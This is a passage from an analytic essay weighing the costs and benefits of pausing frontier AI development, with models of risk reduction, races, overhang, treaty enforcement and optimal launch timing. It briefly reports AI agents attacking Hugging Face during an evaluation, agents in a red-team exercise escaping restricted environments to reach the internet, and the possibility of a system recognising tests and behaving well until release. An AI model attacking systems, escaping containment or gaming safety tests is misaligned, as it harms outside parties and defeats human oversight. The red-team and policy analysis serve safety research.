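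Jones assumes that AI will be developed and asks only how much to invest in making it safe. His model has the benefits of AI arriving on schedule, so it doesn't count the late cures or lost growth that a delay could cause. Someone could therefore agree that heavy spending on safety is justified and still oppose any pause.

Spending more on safety research can also replace some of the delay. In Gan's model, a government could move 20 percent of a company's compute from customers to safety research for the whole 18 months without changing capability research. With the same equations and a productivity of 1, this would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 46 percent. A 12-month pause with no increase in the share of compute for safety research would lower it to 40 percent. Moving the compute would therefore provide most of the pause's benefit without postponing advanced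 AI, although customers would lose about a quarter of the value of their services in the meantime. Researchers learn only 2.7 times as fast with 20 times as much compute, so reducing the risk much further would also take more time.

Jones's method can also value a delay if the losses are counted separately. Suppose a one-year delay lowers the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, this is worth $10,000 to each American, or about $3.4 trillion in total. In the earlier example, where AI would have added one percentage point to American growth, a one-year delay reduced income by $170 billion a year, or about $3.3 trillion over 30 years at a 3 percent discount rate. The delay would roughly break even if lost income were the only loss, but it would have to lower the risk by more than a tenth of a point to make up for late cures as well.

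### Whether a long pause would achieve much

People who agree about the value of lives can still disagree about a pause because they disagree about how much it would reduce the risk of catastrophe. In one online debate, a supporter of slowing down argued that a well-timed pause of five years or less, motivated by safety, could easily cut the risk by half or more because it would massively increase the total amount of safety work. An opponent doubted that even a long, well-timed delay would reduce the risk by more than a tiny amount, but admitted giving little justification for this.

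The two also disagreed about how much a year of delay must reduce the risk to be justified. The supporter put it at about 0.1 percentage points, or only 0.002 if the deaths caused by waiting were the sole drawback. The opponent thought most people's ordinary moral views would put it closer to 1 point. If the risk is 10 percent and a five-year pause halves it, each year removes an average of 1 point, far above the supporter's threshold and about equal to the opponent's. If the whole pause removes only a tenth of a point, each year removes 0.02 points, which is less than both 0.1 and 1. Most of their disagreement about whether to pause would therefore disappear if they agreed on how much risk a pause removes.

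Neither side has direct evidence. Halving the risk in five years means removing about 13 percent of the remaining risk each year. That rate is roughly an eighth of the monthly productivity that Gan derives from the AI Futures Project's guesses, so the supporter's claim is modest by comparison. But Gan's rate applies to a period when AI systems already do much of the research, and research during a pause that began now would rely mostly on humans and weaker models.

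An opponent of delay could be right if safety research on today's models taught people little about superintelligence. Researchers who spend five years learning to control a model that can't deceive its users may be no better prepared for one that can. Amodei's doubts about a pause in 2023 are a version of this concern.

A pause could also reduce the risk very little if developers used the time badly. The AI Futures Project expects most research to advance both safety and capabilities, which makes it hard for a regulator to tell whether a company is really working on safety. It therefore proposes that companies publish nearly everything they do with the compute set aside for safety, so that their rivals would get any improvement in capabilities too. This would discourage companies from using their best methods in safety experiments, which might make the research less useful.

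How much risk a pause removes also depends on its rules. Carlsmith points out that shutting down nearly all AI development makes it hard to allow the safety research that the pause is supposed to make time for. He expects AI systems to do much of this research eventually, since human researchers are scarce and slow, but thinks the amount of time available will still matter. He criticises people who admit that humanity might need to slow down to survive but reject doing so anyway, because in those situations they are in effect saying "then our plan is to die".

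His argument is strongest against people who rule out ever slowing down. It has less force against those who think a pause would hardly lower the risk, since they expect humanity to face nearly the same danger when the pause ends. Carlsmith believes that even limited or temporary restraint can make a significant difference, but he accepts that its costs may sometimes outweigh its benefits even while a serious risk remains.

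*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a 2026 post by a supporter of pausing, called a pause or slowdown pretty likely after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But the writer had become more wary of one after talking to a contributor at Anima Labs.

Companies could narrow the disagreement by measuring how well safety methods developed on one model work on the next, stronger one. If a method that halves one kind of misbehaviour in a model does almost nothing for its successor, that would support the opponent's view that a pause achieves little. If it works nearly as well, time spent on safety now would also help with later models, as Gan assumes. Such tests would show how long safety knowledge stays useful, but they would measure misbehaviour that people can observe and correct, so estimating the probability of a catastrophe from them would still require judgement.

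## Risks that a slowdown creates

A slowdown can increase the danger as well as reduce it. Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. He attaches no probabilities to them, so these are possibilities to check. Several are what Graham and Wiener call risk offsets, because they bring back the danger of an AI catastrophe in another way.

### Development that moves to someone else

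If one country stops, a rival may build the same systems with less care. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) connects this to the "unilateralist's curse", in which many actors can each take a risky step alone, so the least cautious one decides for everybody.

Competition from a rival undoes the benefit of a slowdown only if the rival is close behind and more dangerous than the leader would have been. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead. Bostrom thinks it is unclear which company is ahead, and that any lead is a few months.

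A leader that stops stays ahead for longer than its lead, as Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, explains. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, and the second source dries up as the gap closes. If the follower was keeping pace before the leader stopped, and its own research speed stays constant, then:

time to catch up = lead × −ln(1 − s) / s

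If a leading AI developer stops, the time a follower needs to catch up depends on how much of the follower's progress was coming from the leader when the leader stopped. With a six-month lead, a follower that got half its progress this way needs about eight months to catch up, and one that got 80 percent needs 12. Gan arrives at about 80 percent by working backwards from the AI Futures Project's guess that catching up would take a year. Nobody has measured the share, and a leader with better security might lower it.

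In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race at full speed. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research, the chance falls to 29 percent, almost as low as the 27 percent from a joint pause of the same length. A lone pause therefore looks worthwhile as long as it ends before the rival takes the lead. But these figures hold only if the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other, for example by defending everyone against its rival's AI. If both countries instead go on to finish, even a joint pause of 24 months leaves a 79 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 7 percent if the first to finish ends the danger.

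The timing of the delay also matters. In Gan's scenario, a monthly cap on risk, or a rule that companies may use only older models for research, lowers the leader's probability of catastrophe but raises the world's. Both rules slow the leader mostly near the end, when systems are very capable and the follower can catch up. Minimum compute shares spread the delay out. These results weaken the case for a late pause unless the rival pauses too.

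A leader can also slow down without stopping. In the same scenario, it stays ahead indefinitely if it spends about 0.9 percent of its compute on capability research, instead of the usual 50 percent. At 0.5 percent, the rival could overtake it after about 20 months. Even if the leader stays ahead, slowing down shrinks its lead, which leaves less room for another pause later.

A slowdown can also make AI research less visible to the public within one country. Bostrom gives the example of a pause that exempts national security, so that research shifts to the military, with less public oversight and perhaps less skilled safety work. This requires a military with the chips and staff to continue, or contractors who can do the work. The pause could cover government projects too, though governments may refuse. Racing would also promote secrecy and hinder public debate, according to *Superintelligence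 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

### When companies can slow down without a government

Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would hold back on their own. In their model, each firm can change its speed at any time, and safety work advances at a steady rate, slower than the firms' top speed. A disaster can happen only when the stronger firm's models exceed what safety work can handle, and its probability at any moment stays the same or rises as that gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until one happens, each firm earns more as its own models improve and less as its rival's do.

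Firms that "pace" advance exactly as fast as safety work. Suppose, for illustration, that developing at top speed raises a firm's profits by 30 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 20 percent, and that safety work moves at half the top speed. Profits then grow by 10 percent a year if both firms race and by 5 percent if both pace, so racing together is better for them if the hazard of catastrophe is below 5 percent a year. A leader that paces while its rival races gives up 15 percentage points of growth, so slowing alone is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 15 percent.

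| Hazard per year when models outrun safety | What firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing only |
| 5% to 15% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 15% | Pacing, but no longer racing |

In the middle range, both firms would earn more by pacing, but racing remains an equilibrium because neither firm gains by changing its behaviour alone. A leader that expects its rival to race regardless would gain a short period of safety by slowing down, but lose its lead. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, such a leader would earn 1.5 percent less by slowing down than by racing at once.

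The firms in the illustration would race even with a 4 percent chance of disaster each year, which amounts to a one in three chance within ten years. They would accept this risk because they would lose only their profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about the harm to society would be more willing to slow down. A government that counts everyone's lives would want a slowdown in many cases where companies would not choose one.

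Pacing can begin with a period of racing. A firm that is behind races until it catches up. A leader that is already ahead of safety work may race a little further, which keeps its profitable lead for longer, and then pause until its rival and safety work catch up. Both firms then continue at the speed of safety work. If safety work is too far behind, the leader never pauses, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and leave it exposed to the danger for too long. Firms are therefore more likely to cooperate before the gap grows large.

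Secrecy makes cooperation harder. Suppose each firm paces until it sees that the other has started racing, and then races forever. If a firm can keep new models hidden for a while, it can cheat and build a lead before its rival responds. With the numbers above (a hazard of 6 percent and a discount rate of 15 percent), pacing lasts only if new models are revealed within about a year. At a hazard of 5.5 percent, the limit is six months. Amodei has proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, which would shorten the period of secrecy.

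*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a race between AI labs and finds that when one lab slows to the speed that would be best for all of them together, the others slow only part of the way. In the model, removing the competition for commercial advantage closes more than 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and coordination. The model also implies that a voluntary accord does not slow the race at all if each lab can still choose how much compute it uses for research.

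AI companies are under pressure from investors, and from their own compute contracts, to keep revenue growing. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic alone made compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company could use its chips to serve customers during a pause in training, but a long pause might make such commitments hard to meet. Bostrom also worries that a pause could cause a recession, which might make people more hostile to one another.

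### Overhang

During a pause, manufacturers keep making chips and researchers may keep finding better methods. When the pause ends, developers can use all of these advances and chips at once. Bostrom fears that the resulting burst of progress would be more dangerous than steady development, partly because people would have had less experience living with weaker systems.

The equations in Gan's work on risk ceilings give an idea of the size of the jump. In the scenario used there, development takes 18 months at full speed and compute doubles every six months. Four times as much compute doubles the speed of research. If companies pause at the start and then return to full speed, with half of their compute on capability research as before, the results are:

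| Length of pause | Compute when it ends | Time for the remaining development | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 18 months | 0 |
| 12 months | 4× | 11 months | 5 months |
| 24 months | 16× | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |
| 60 months | 1,024× | 1 month | 43 months |

A one-year pause therefore postpones the most advanced AI by only about five months, so it forgoes fewer benefits but also gains less time for safety work. A five-year pause would compress 18 months of progress into one month, which is too fast for anyone to test the new systems properly, let alone adapt to them.

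The jump is this large only if companies keep buying chips at the same rate. A long ban on training would remove one of their main reasons to buy, although they would still need chips to serve customers. Overhang does net harm only if faster advances add more danger than they remove by shortening the time spent at each dangerous level. That is plausible, but no one has measured it.

The 2026 pauses provide little evidence about this because they were short. At the same assumed growth rate, a company's compute would increase by about 4 percent in 11 days and 17 percent in six weeks.

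Regulators could limit overhang by lifting a pause gradually, so that companies take the remaining steps at the pace they kept before it. They could also restrict the computing power and algorithmic progress that would otherwise accumulate during the pause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limits on both, since capabilities can keep improving if a treaty restricts only one. Its drafters hope that the research restrictions would have negligible effects outside AI, but within AI they might have to be fairly broad, which would also make useful research harder. Without such limits, a very long pause could end with dangerous systems running on consumer hardware, which no government could control.

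### Cheating and enforcement

If rivals agree to slow down together, neither gains an advantage, but each is tempted to continue in secret. Gan models the choice with illustrative payoffs. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances while the other pauses, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6.

If inspectors catch a cheater in time, the other country resumes development and both end up with a payoff of 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32 percent. But at that threshold, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time.

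Inspectors have to work faster as the pause goes on, because with more compute a cheater needs less time to reach the frozen frontier. In Gan's scenario, that time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years. Faster inspections cost more, and after almost 19 months they cost more than the countries gain by cooperating. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months. If they cost twice as much, neither country would accept the agreement. A verified commitment to matching safety research would extend the original 19 months to about 25.

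The AI Futures Project's plan would have the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, far longer than any of these periods. Gan chose the payoffs and inspection costs without evidence about their real values, so the exact dates mean little. But the shrinking window is a real problem for a long agreement, and limits on the growth of compute would ease it.

Arms control provides some precedents. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in 1960. In 1961 the Soviet Union abruptly resumed testing and soon exploded the largest bomb in history, which suggests that its scientists had used the pause to prepare. Later agreements worked better when the parties could check compliance. *Who Can Say No?* points out that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to admit each other's inspectors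 to their missile sites. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge programme to develop them despite joining.

Large data centres are probably easier to find than biological laboratories because they need a lot of electricity and specialised chips. But software is harder to inspect than missiles, and a country may refuse inspections that would reveal its military or commercial secrets.

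Bostrom fears that the apparatus for policing a pause could push society toward totalitarianism. This becomes more likely if better algorithms let people build dangerous systems with fewer chips, because inspectors would then have to watch smaller computers and more researchers. Inspections under the 1987 INF Treaty gave neither the US nor the Soviet government power over ordinary citizens, since they covered a limited number of military sites. An AI agreement restricted to the largest data centres could work similarly for a few years, but a permanent ban on the underlying research probably could not.

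### Pauses that come too early or last too long

If people pause before the danger is visible and nothing happens, they may conclude that the pause was pointless and refuse the next one. Unheeded warnings could also lose credibility when no catastrophe follows. The open letter of March 2023 is a partial test, because it called for a pause that did not happen, and no catastrophe occurred. A larger movement still formed in 2026, when more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". By then, though, AI agents had attacked real computer systems, so the new warnings had fresh evidence.

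Rules that start a pause when a model fails particular tests avoid most of this problem, since the failure is a visible reason to stop. They don't protect against dangers that the tests miss. Bostrom also mentions that hasty regulation could produce paperwork that slows useful applications without reducing the real risks. Calls for a pause could also polarise opinion or lead companies to sideline their safety researchers.

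A temporary pause can become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time the launch date arrives, the immediate danger may seem to outweigh the distant benefit, so people postpone the launch again. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but a single dominant developer or an international body could keep postponing for a long time.

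Even a small chance that a pause lasts far longer than planned matters. If a one-year pause has a 5 percent chance of lasting 20 years instead, its expected length is 1.95 years, which almost doubles the expected loss of lives and income.

Some past moratoria ended once new safeguards were in place, while another was repeatedly extended. In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. A conference at Asilomar in California agreed on precautions the next year, and the research resumed. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding some experiments that could make influenza and related threats more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017 with a new review procedure. In 1992 the US began a nine-month moratorium on nuclear tests, but presidents kept extending it, and the country carried out no nuclear explosions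 for more than 30 years.

The biologists wanted to continue and expected useful products, and AI companies have an even stronger commercial reason to resume. An AI pause is therefore more likely to end too soon than to last forever, unless a strong international body enforces it. A pause that expired unless renewed would be less likely to become a permanent ban, but development would restart automatically even if the safety work had failed.

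OpenAI's pauses in 2026 ended quickly. Heath's (2026) *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* reported that the company paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the pause to the Hugging Face attack and early signs that the company's coming model, Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. In September, OpenAI paused again after a research model gained limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October.

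During the 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet, and the company fixed these before restarting training. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, later reported more weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. They had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

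OpenAI's pause is good evidence that a short pause can lead to better security, though the company might have done the same work without stopping. It is weaker evidence about safety overall, because OpenAI judged for itself when to resume. The pause was too short to show whether a rival would have overtaken OpenAI during a longer one.

### Who does the slowing

Bostrom compares three ways to organise a pause. Their risks differ enough that an estimate for one should not be applied to the others.

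| | A leader uses up its lead | National moratorium | International agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long it can last | Until a rival catches up | As long as the government wants, though foreign rivals may overtake | As long as the parties can detect cheating in time |
| Where development may move | To the next company | Abroad or into the military | To countries that stay out, or into secret projects |
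| Chance of becoming permanent | Very low | Moderate | Highest |
| Who gains power | Hardly anyone | The national government | Whoever runs the enforcement |
| Overhang | Small | Grows with length | Large unless the agreement limits chips and algorithms |

A slowdown creates the fewest new dangers when the leading AI developer slows down by using up its lead, which requires no new regulator. But a lead of only a few months may not give it time to solve a hard safety problem, and in a close race it has almost no time to slow down. If its reasons are clear, a competitor might agree to stop too.

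A national moratorium on AI could become permanent. Bostrom thinks this is less likely if officials adopt it for practical reasons than if a mass movement against AI brings it about. Letting developers proceed once they meet safety standards would be better in theory than a fixed ban, but regulators would struggle to define the standards precisely.

An international agreement gives each country the best protection against being overtaken and, if it covers military work, against AI development moving into the armed forces, but it also needs the most enforcement. Bostrom sees more promise in a limited version, in which two leading countries suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle. For a pause of up to about a year, this would keep most of the protection and avoid much of the surveillance and overhang.

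### What people gain from the extra time

A slowdown also has good side effects, which are at least as hard to measure as the bad ones. Some could come just from campaigning for a slowdown. Bostrom suggests that governments unwilling to pause might fund more safety research instead.

A pause also gives software owners more time to install repairs, which can be slow to reach them. One flaw that OpenAI found during its tests was in Brotli, a data compression tool that popular web software uses. Brotli's developers had corrected the cause in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version, so users remained exposed for months to an attack that could run code on their systems.

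Laws take longer still. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared about halfway through, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models. A six-week delay would hardly help a legislature that needs three years. A delay of a year or two might let it finish a law before the next large advance, but that would help only if the legislature used the time and the law was good.

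A slowdown benefits workers by making the change more gradual. Suppose a million people do a certain job, 40,000 of them leave by choice each year, and AI lets employers manage with 200,000 fewer. If the change takes two years, 80,000 leave by choice and employers lay off the other 120,000. If it takes four years, employers lay off 40,000.

The economists Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found in 1993 that long-serving workers who lost their jobs at struggling firms in Pennsylvania earned about 25 percent less in the long run. At a salary of $50,000, the slower change would spare 80,000 people a loss of $12,500 a year each, or $1 billion a year in total. But employers' savings would come later, losing them the equivalent of 200,000 years of work, worth $10 billion. The workers' gain would equal the employers' loss if the workers' lower pay would have lasted ten years. People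 with shorter service usually lose less when they change jobs, so in this example the workers' gain is probably smaller than the employers' loss.

The calculation omits the effects of mass layoffs on health, families and towns, which could reverse its result. It also assumes that slowing AI slows layoffs. A pause in training would not slow layoffs at first, because employers could keep adopting existing models.

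## Calculating the best length of delay

Solving an equation that includes both the deaths a delay causes and the risk it removes gives the length of delay at which they balance. Bostrom builds a series of such equations. He takes a person-affecting view, so he looks for the launch date that maximizes the total years of life that people alive today can expect.

### Surgery and the go/no-go test

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease. He rejects several writers' comparison to Russian roulette because people will still die if superintelligence is never built, most of them within a few decades. Without an operation, the patient will probably live for some months, with a small risk of death each day that adds up. The operation could kill the patient immediately, but if it works, it brings many years of better health. Whether to operate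 now depends on how fast the disease is progressing and whether a better surgeon may soon be available.

One commenter on Bostrom's paper objected that patients decide for themselves whether to have surgery, whereas his analysis has a social planner decide and ignores what people want apart from long and healthy lives. Bostrom replied that patients still benefit from knowing the odds, and that his analysis can inform whoever ends up deciding about AI.

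His simplest test compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Worldwide life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so he gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 percent of such people die each year, and at that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when:

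(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the limit on x would be 33 percent. It would be 67 percent if those 60 years were also twice as good as life today.

Bostrom notes that these limits apply to extinction, so people could tolerate a higher chance of losing control of an AI if some losses of control would leave survivors. Waiting may still be better than a launch that passes the test. At a 90 percent chance of extinction, launching today gives people 140 expected years of life instead of 40, but waiting ten years for the risk to fall to 30 percent would give them far more.

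### The formula for when to launch

To find the best date, Bostrom assumes that people die at a rate of m₀ = 1/40, or 2.5 percent a year, until the launch. If it succeeds, the rate falls to m₁ = 1/1,400. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Safety work lowers the catastrophe probability by the same fraction every year, so after t years it has fallen from p₀ to p = p₀ × e^(−rt). A fall of 10 percent a year corresponds to r = −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. With a launch after t years, a person's expected remaining life is:

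(1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p) / m₁

The first part is the years people live before the launch. The second is the chance of living until the launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years of life that follow.

Suppose the catastrophe probability is 20 percent and 1,000 people are deciding whether to wait another year. During the year 25 of them will die, and on average 20 of those would have survived an immediate launch. In return, everyone gets one more year of ordinary life before facing the risk. That is worth about 1,000 years in total, or less than one of the 1,400-year lives. The year of safety work therefore has to save about 19 more people at the launch, which means lowering the catastrophe probability by about 2 percentage points. In general, waiting pays as long as:

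r × p > m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁

The left side is the yearly fall in risk, and the right side is what it has to exceed. They are equal when:

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

People should launch once the risk has fallen to this threshold, or immediately if it is already lower. The formula has almost the same form as the one in Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, but the danger of waiting is ordinary death instead of human extinction from other causes. Ordinary death is much more likely, so the threshold is much higher. If safety work removes 20 percent of the risk each year, the threshold is about 10 percent, compared with 0.5 percent in Binder's model when the risk of extinction from other causes is 0.1 percent a year.

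If safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, the threshold is 0.0243 / 0.1304, or 18.6 percent. A starting risk of 50 percent takes 9.4 years to fall to that level, and one of 20 percent takes about eight months. A starting risk of 5 percent is already below the threshold. The table gives results from the same formula for other rates.

| Risk removed each year | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait from 5% | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
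|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 31 years |
| 5% | 32% | none | none | 8.8 years | 21 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15 years |
| 20% | 9.8% | none | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

(Bostrom's own table gives 14 years for the top right entry. A commenter who reran the model found the mistake, and the formula confirms the correction.)

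If the risk of extinction starts at 50 percent, the best delay is longest when safety work progresses at a moderate rate. Fast progress soon lowers the risk to an acceptable level. With almost no progress, people would die during the delay for little reduction in risk, so it is better to launch at once despite the 50 percent risk.

Someone who starts at 50 percent and waits 9.4 years has a 21 percent chance of dying before the launch and a 64 percent chance of reaching the long life afterwards, compared with 50 percent for an immediate launch.

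Surveys of AI researchers report median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent. A 10 percent risk would justify a delay only if safety work removed more than about 20 percent of the remaining risk each year. At 5 percent, it would have to remove more than about 37 percent.

### Discounting, better lives and diminishing value

The basic model counts a year of life in the 30th century as much as next year. If people discount the future at 3 percent a year, 1,400 expected years count as about 33 and 40 expected years as about 18. A successful launch is then worth less than twice an ordinary life instead of 35 times as much. The limit in the go/no-go test drops from 97 percent to 44 percent. The threshold for launching becomes:

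p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r + discount rate)

If safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, the best delay ends when the risk has fallen to 15.1 percent. That takes 11.3 years from a starting risk of 50 percent and 2.6 years from 20 percent. When the risk is near 20 percent, another year's delay is worthwhile if it removes at least about 1.3 percentage points.

Bostrom also allows for life getting better after a successful launch. If a year is then twice as good as one today, and people still discount at 3 percent, the threshold rises to 24.7 percent. Even infinitely good lives would raise it only to 34 percent, because better lives after launch are also a reason to make sure the launch succeeds.

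Better lives after the launch can also reverse the effect of discounting. If quality of life doesn't improve, impatient people wait longer, because they put little value on the centuries they might gain and don't want to risk the years they already have. If life after the launch is twice as good, they also want the good years to start sooner. With 10 percent safety progress, the threshold is then 19 percent without discounting, 25 percent at a 3 percent discount rate and 28 percent at 5 percent.

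Another extension makes each extra year worth less than the one before. Few people would accept a coin toss between a doubled lifespan and instant death, though the expected number of years is the same whether or not they take it. Bostrom uses a curve from health economics in which the value of a lifespan is proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74. A life 35 times as long is then about 14 times as valuable.

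| Assumptions, added one after another | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3 percent discount rate | 15.1% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch twice as good | 24.7% | none | 6.7 years |
| Extra years worth less and less | 18 to 21% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

The last assumption makes people only a little more cautious, partly because the curve is so gentle. Someone with this curve would accept a 40 percent chance of immediate death in return for doubling their remaining life, and many people surely wouldn't. A more cautious person might accept at most 13 percent, which corresponds to a power of 0.2. In the go/no-go test without discounting, that person would accept a risk of up to 51 percent for a 1,400-year life, compared with 93 percent under Bostrom's curve.

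### Why the best pause comes late

The calculations so far assume that safety work proceeds at a constant speed. Bostrom thinks it will speed up once a system exists that could be launched, because researchers can study that system, run it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the work. He calls this a "safety windfall". He expects progress to slow again as researchers use up the easier improvements.

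In one of his eight scenarios, developers need five years to build such a system, and the risk falls by 10 percent a year during that time. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about three and a half months, 25 percent a year for the next year, 10 percent a year for the following five years, and 2 percent a year after that.

If the risk starts at 50 percent, it falls to 30 percent by the time the system is ready, 21 percent after the first burst of progress, and 15 percent after the following year. The best choice is to launch then, after a pause of 1.3 years. While safety work removes 25 percent of the risk a year, waiting is worthwhile until the risk is about 9 percent. Once progress slows to 10 percent a year, waiting is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 20 percent, and by then it is already down to 15 percent. Pauses of 3.6 months and 1.3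 years recur in Bostrom's results because the two periods of fast progress end at those points. He assumed the dates of those periods, so the figures don't show how long a real pause should last.

Bostrom then lets the decision-maker speed up the first five years as well. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best plan is to build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years, and launch at a risk of about 10.5 percent, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Without the speed-up, people would launch four years later at a risk of about 8.2 percent.

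The advantage of rushing depends on the system being harmless until launch. But a finished model can be dangerous inside the company. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any release. If an unreleased system carried a 2 percent chance of catastrophe each year, the total risk would be about 12.8 percent under the rushed plan and about 8.8 percent under the slower one, a gap of four points instead of about two. In Gan's model, each stronger system adds danger during development, so the model favours an earlier pause.

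### When death rates change or tests reveal the danger

Fewer people would die during a delay if ordinary medicine lowered mortality before launch. In the basic formula, if it lowered mortality to the level expected after a launch, m₀ would equal m₁ and the threshold would be zero, so people should wait until safety work stopped helping. Discounting and the hope of a better life after launch limit how long they should wait. In the five-year scenario with a starting risk of 50 percent, this lower mortality lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.1 years, or to 6.3 if the discount rate is 1.5 percent.

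The medical breakthrough doesn't have to arrive before the decision. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that, within five years, ageing will do 90 percent less harm. They could then wait 50 years for safer AI, and their total risk of dying in that time would be the same as people now face in less than ten years.

A commenter complained that Bostrom treats the possibility of longer lives without superintelligence as a side case and never estimates its probability, although he models safety progress in great detail. Replying to another commenter who had recommended cryonics (preserving people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later), Bostrom wrote that better longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile, but that technical progress has been slow so far. The omission matters because, if medicine without superintelligence were going to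 double people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 80, the threshold in the basic model would fall from 18.6 percent to 10 percent, and the wait from a starting risk of 20 percent would increase from eight months to 6.6 years.

Mortality could also rise if systems just short of superintelligence helped people make bioweapons or start wars. If mortality doubles to 5 percent a year when the system is ready, the best pause stays at 1.3 years for a starting catastrophe risk of 50 percent, but shortens from three years to 1.3 for a starting risk of 80 percent.

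In the last extension, people don't know how dangerous the system is. They consider seven levels of risk equally likely, from a 1 percent to a 99 percent chance of catastrophe. Each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, they run a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Just before the first test, their average estimate of the risk is 40 percent. They then revise it using Bayes' rule (the standard way to update a probability on new evidence), to about 24 percent if the system passes or about 64 percent if it fails.

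With tests, the best launch date depends on the results. In the five-year scenario, the average wait is 4.7 months for systems whose true risk is 1 percent and 5.6 years for those whose true risk is 99 percent. Compared with the best fixed pause, testing doubles the average wait from 1.5 to three years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 percent. If the system is available today and later progress stays at 10 percent a year, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the average risk. People are still better off on average, because systems that pass the tests are released sooner.

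This assumes that a dangerous system can't hide its nature. If it could recognise a test and behave well until launch, it would pass every time, and each pass would make people more willing to release it. Bostrom stresses that tests help only if the people in charge act on the results.

### How much the answer depends on the assumptions

Of the assumptions, the death rate has the greatest effect on short delays. Bostrom assumes 2.5 percent a year, more than three times the real rate of about 0.8 percent. The real rate will rise as people now alive get older, so 1 percent is a reasonable figure for the next decade or two.

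The only death rate that matters when comparing launching now with launching a year later is the rate at the time of the decision, so the correction is easy to make. With a death rate of 1 percent a year, the risk threshold for launching falls from 18.6 percent to 8 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent, people should wait about eight and a half years instead of eight months. Near 20 percent, a year's wait has to lower the risk by about 0.7 percentage points to be worthwhile, instead of 2. If the starting risk is 10 percent, waiting is worthwhile as long as safety work removes more than 8 percent of that risk a year, instead of 20 percent.

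| Change to the basic model (risk falls 10% a year) | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 18.6% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 1% of people die each year before the launch | 8.0% | 8.6 years | 17 years |
| A successful launch gives people 200 years | 15.3% | 2.5 years | 11 years |
| A successful launch gives people 60 years | 6.4% | 11 years | 19 years |
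| Half of failures bring 1,400 years of misery | 12.4% | 4.5 years | 13 years |

The 1,400-year figure has little effect on the results. Cutting it to 200 delays the launch by only about two years, and making it infinite would raise the threshold only to 19 percent. The figure matters more when the gain in lifespan is small. If superintelligence cured some diseases but didn't stop ageing, so that people had 60 years left instead of 40, the best wait from a starting risk of 50 percent would double to about 19 years.

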